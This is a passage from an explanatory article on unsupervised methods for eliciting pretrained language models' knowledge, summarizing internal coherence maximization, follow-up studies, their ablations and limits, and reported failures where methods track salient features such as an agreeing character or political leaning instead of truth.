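| Judging solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers that reflect common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
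| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important part of their method. Logical consistency mainly kept the search away from a degenerate solution. Removing the logical rule made results only moderately worse on the questions about misconceptions, but the rule was crucial on the third task, where the search without it almost always gave every example the same label.

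A follow-up, *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026), gave logical consistency a larger role. It tested simpler methods on the same tasks. One feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples and makes each round of predictions logically consistent. After fine-tuning, this closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on correct labels. On two tasks, enforcing consistency on the model's first guesses and then fine-tuning on them was almost enough. The two findings are compatible because Wen and colleagues removed the logical rule from a method that already had mutual predictability, while Shrivastava and colleagues added it to weaker methods. Feeding predictions back may also increase mutual predictability indirectly.

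Shrivastava and colleagues also found reasons to discount some of the results. On the questions about misconceptions, the consistency rule used the correct labels. It forced the false answers "London", "Rome" and "Moscow" to the same question to share one label, so recognizing one as false meant labeling the others false too. When they reran the original method on the third task, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. When they increased the training set from about 2,000 to 30,000 examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about ten points, while the label-free methods improved much less or collapsed.

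*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats internal coherence maximization, debate between models and repeated training on a model's own predictions as ways of maximizing the joint probability of all the answers under the pretrained model. This kind of coherence is much broader than agreement with the laws of logic and probability. The theory predicts that these methods work when the pretrained model's probabilities are close to those of the process that generates the real data. If the pretrained model has learned a widespread human error, the most coherent answers may repeat it.

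Wen and colleagues found a simpler limit when they tested their method on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the pretrained model links the sun to a poem's quality.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another feature stands out more than truth. When they added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than ten points. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than five points. They also tested whether the methods could identify which political claims were factually correct, but almost every method sorted the claims by political leaning instead. The methods included contrast-consistent search and a relative of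 internal coherence maximization that needs less compute. Combining several probes only partly helped.

Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has correct labels, such failures may stay hidden until they do serious damage. They leave open whether more demanding consistency properties would work better than the simple ones these methods use.
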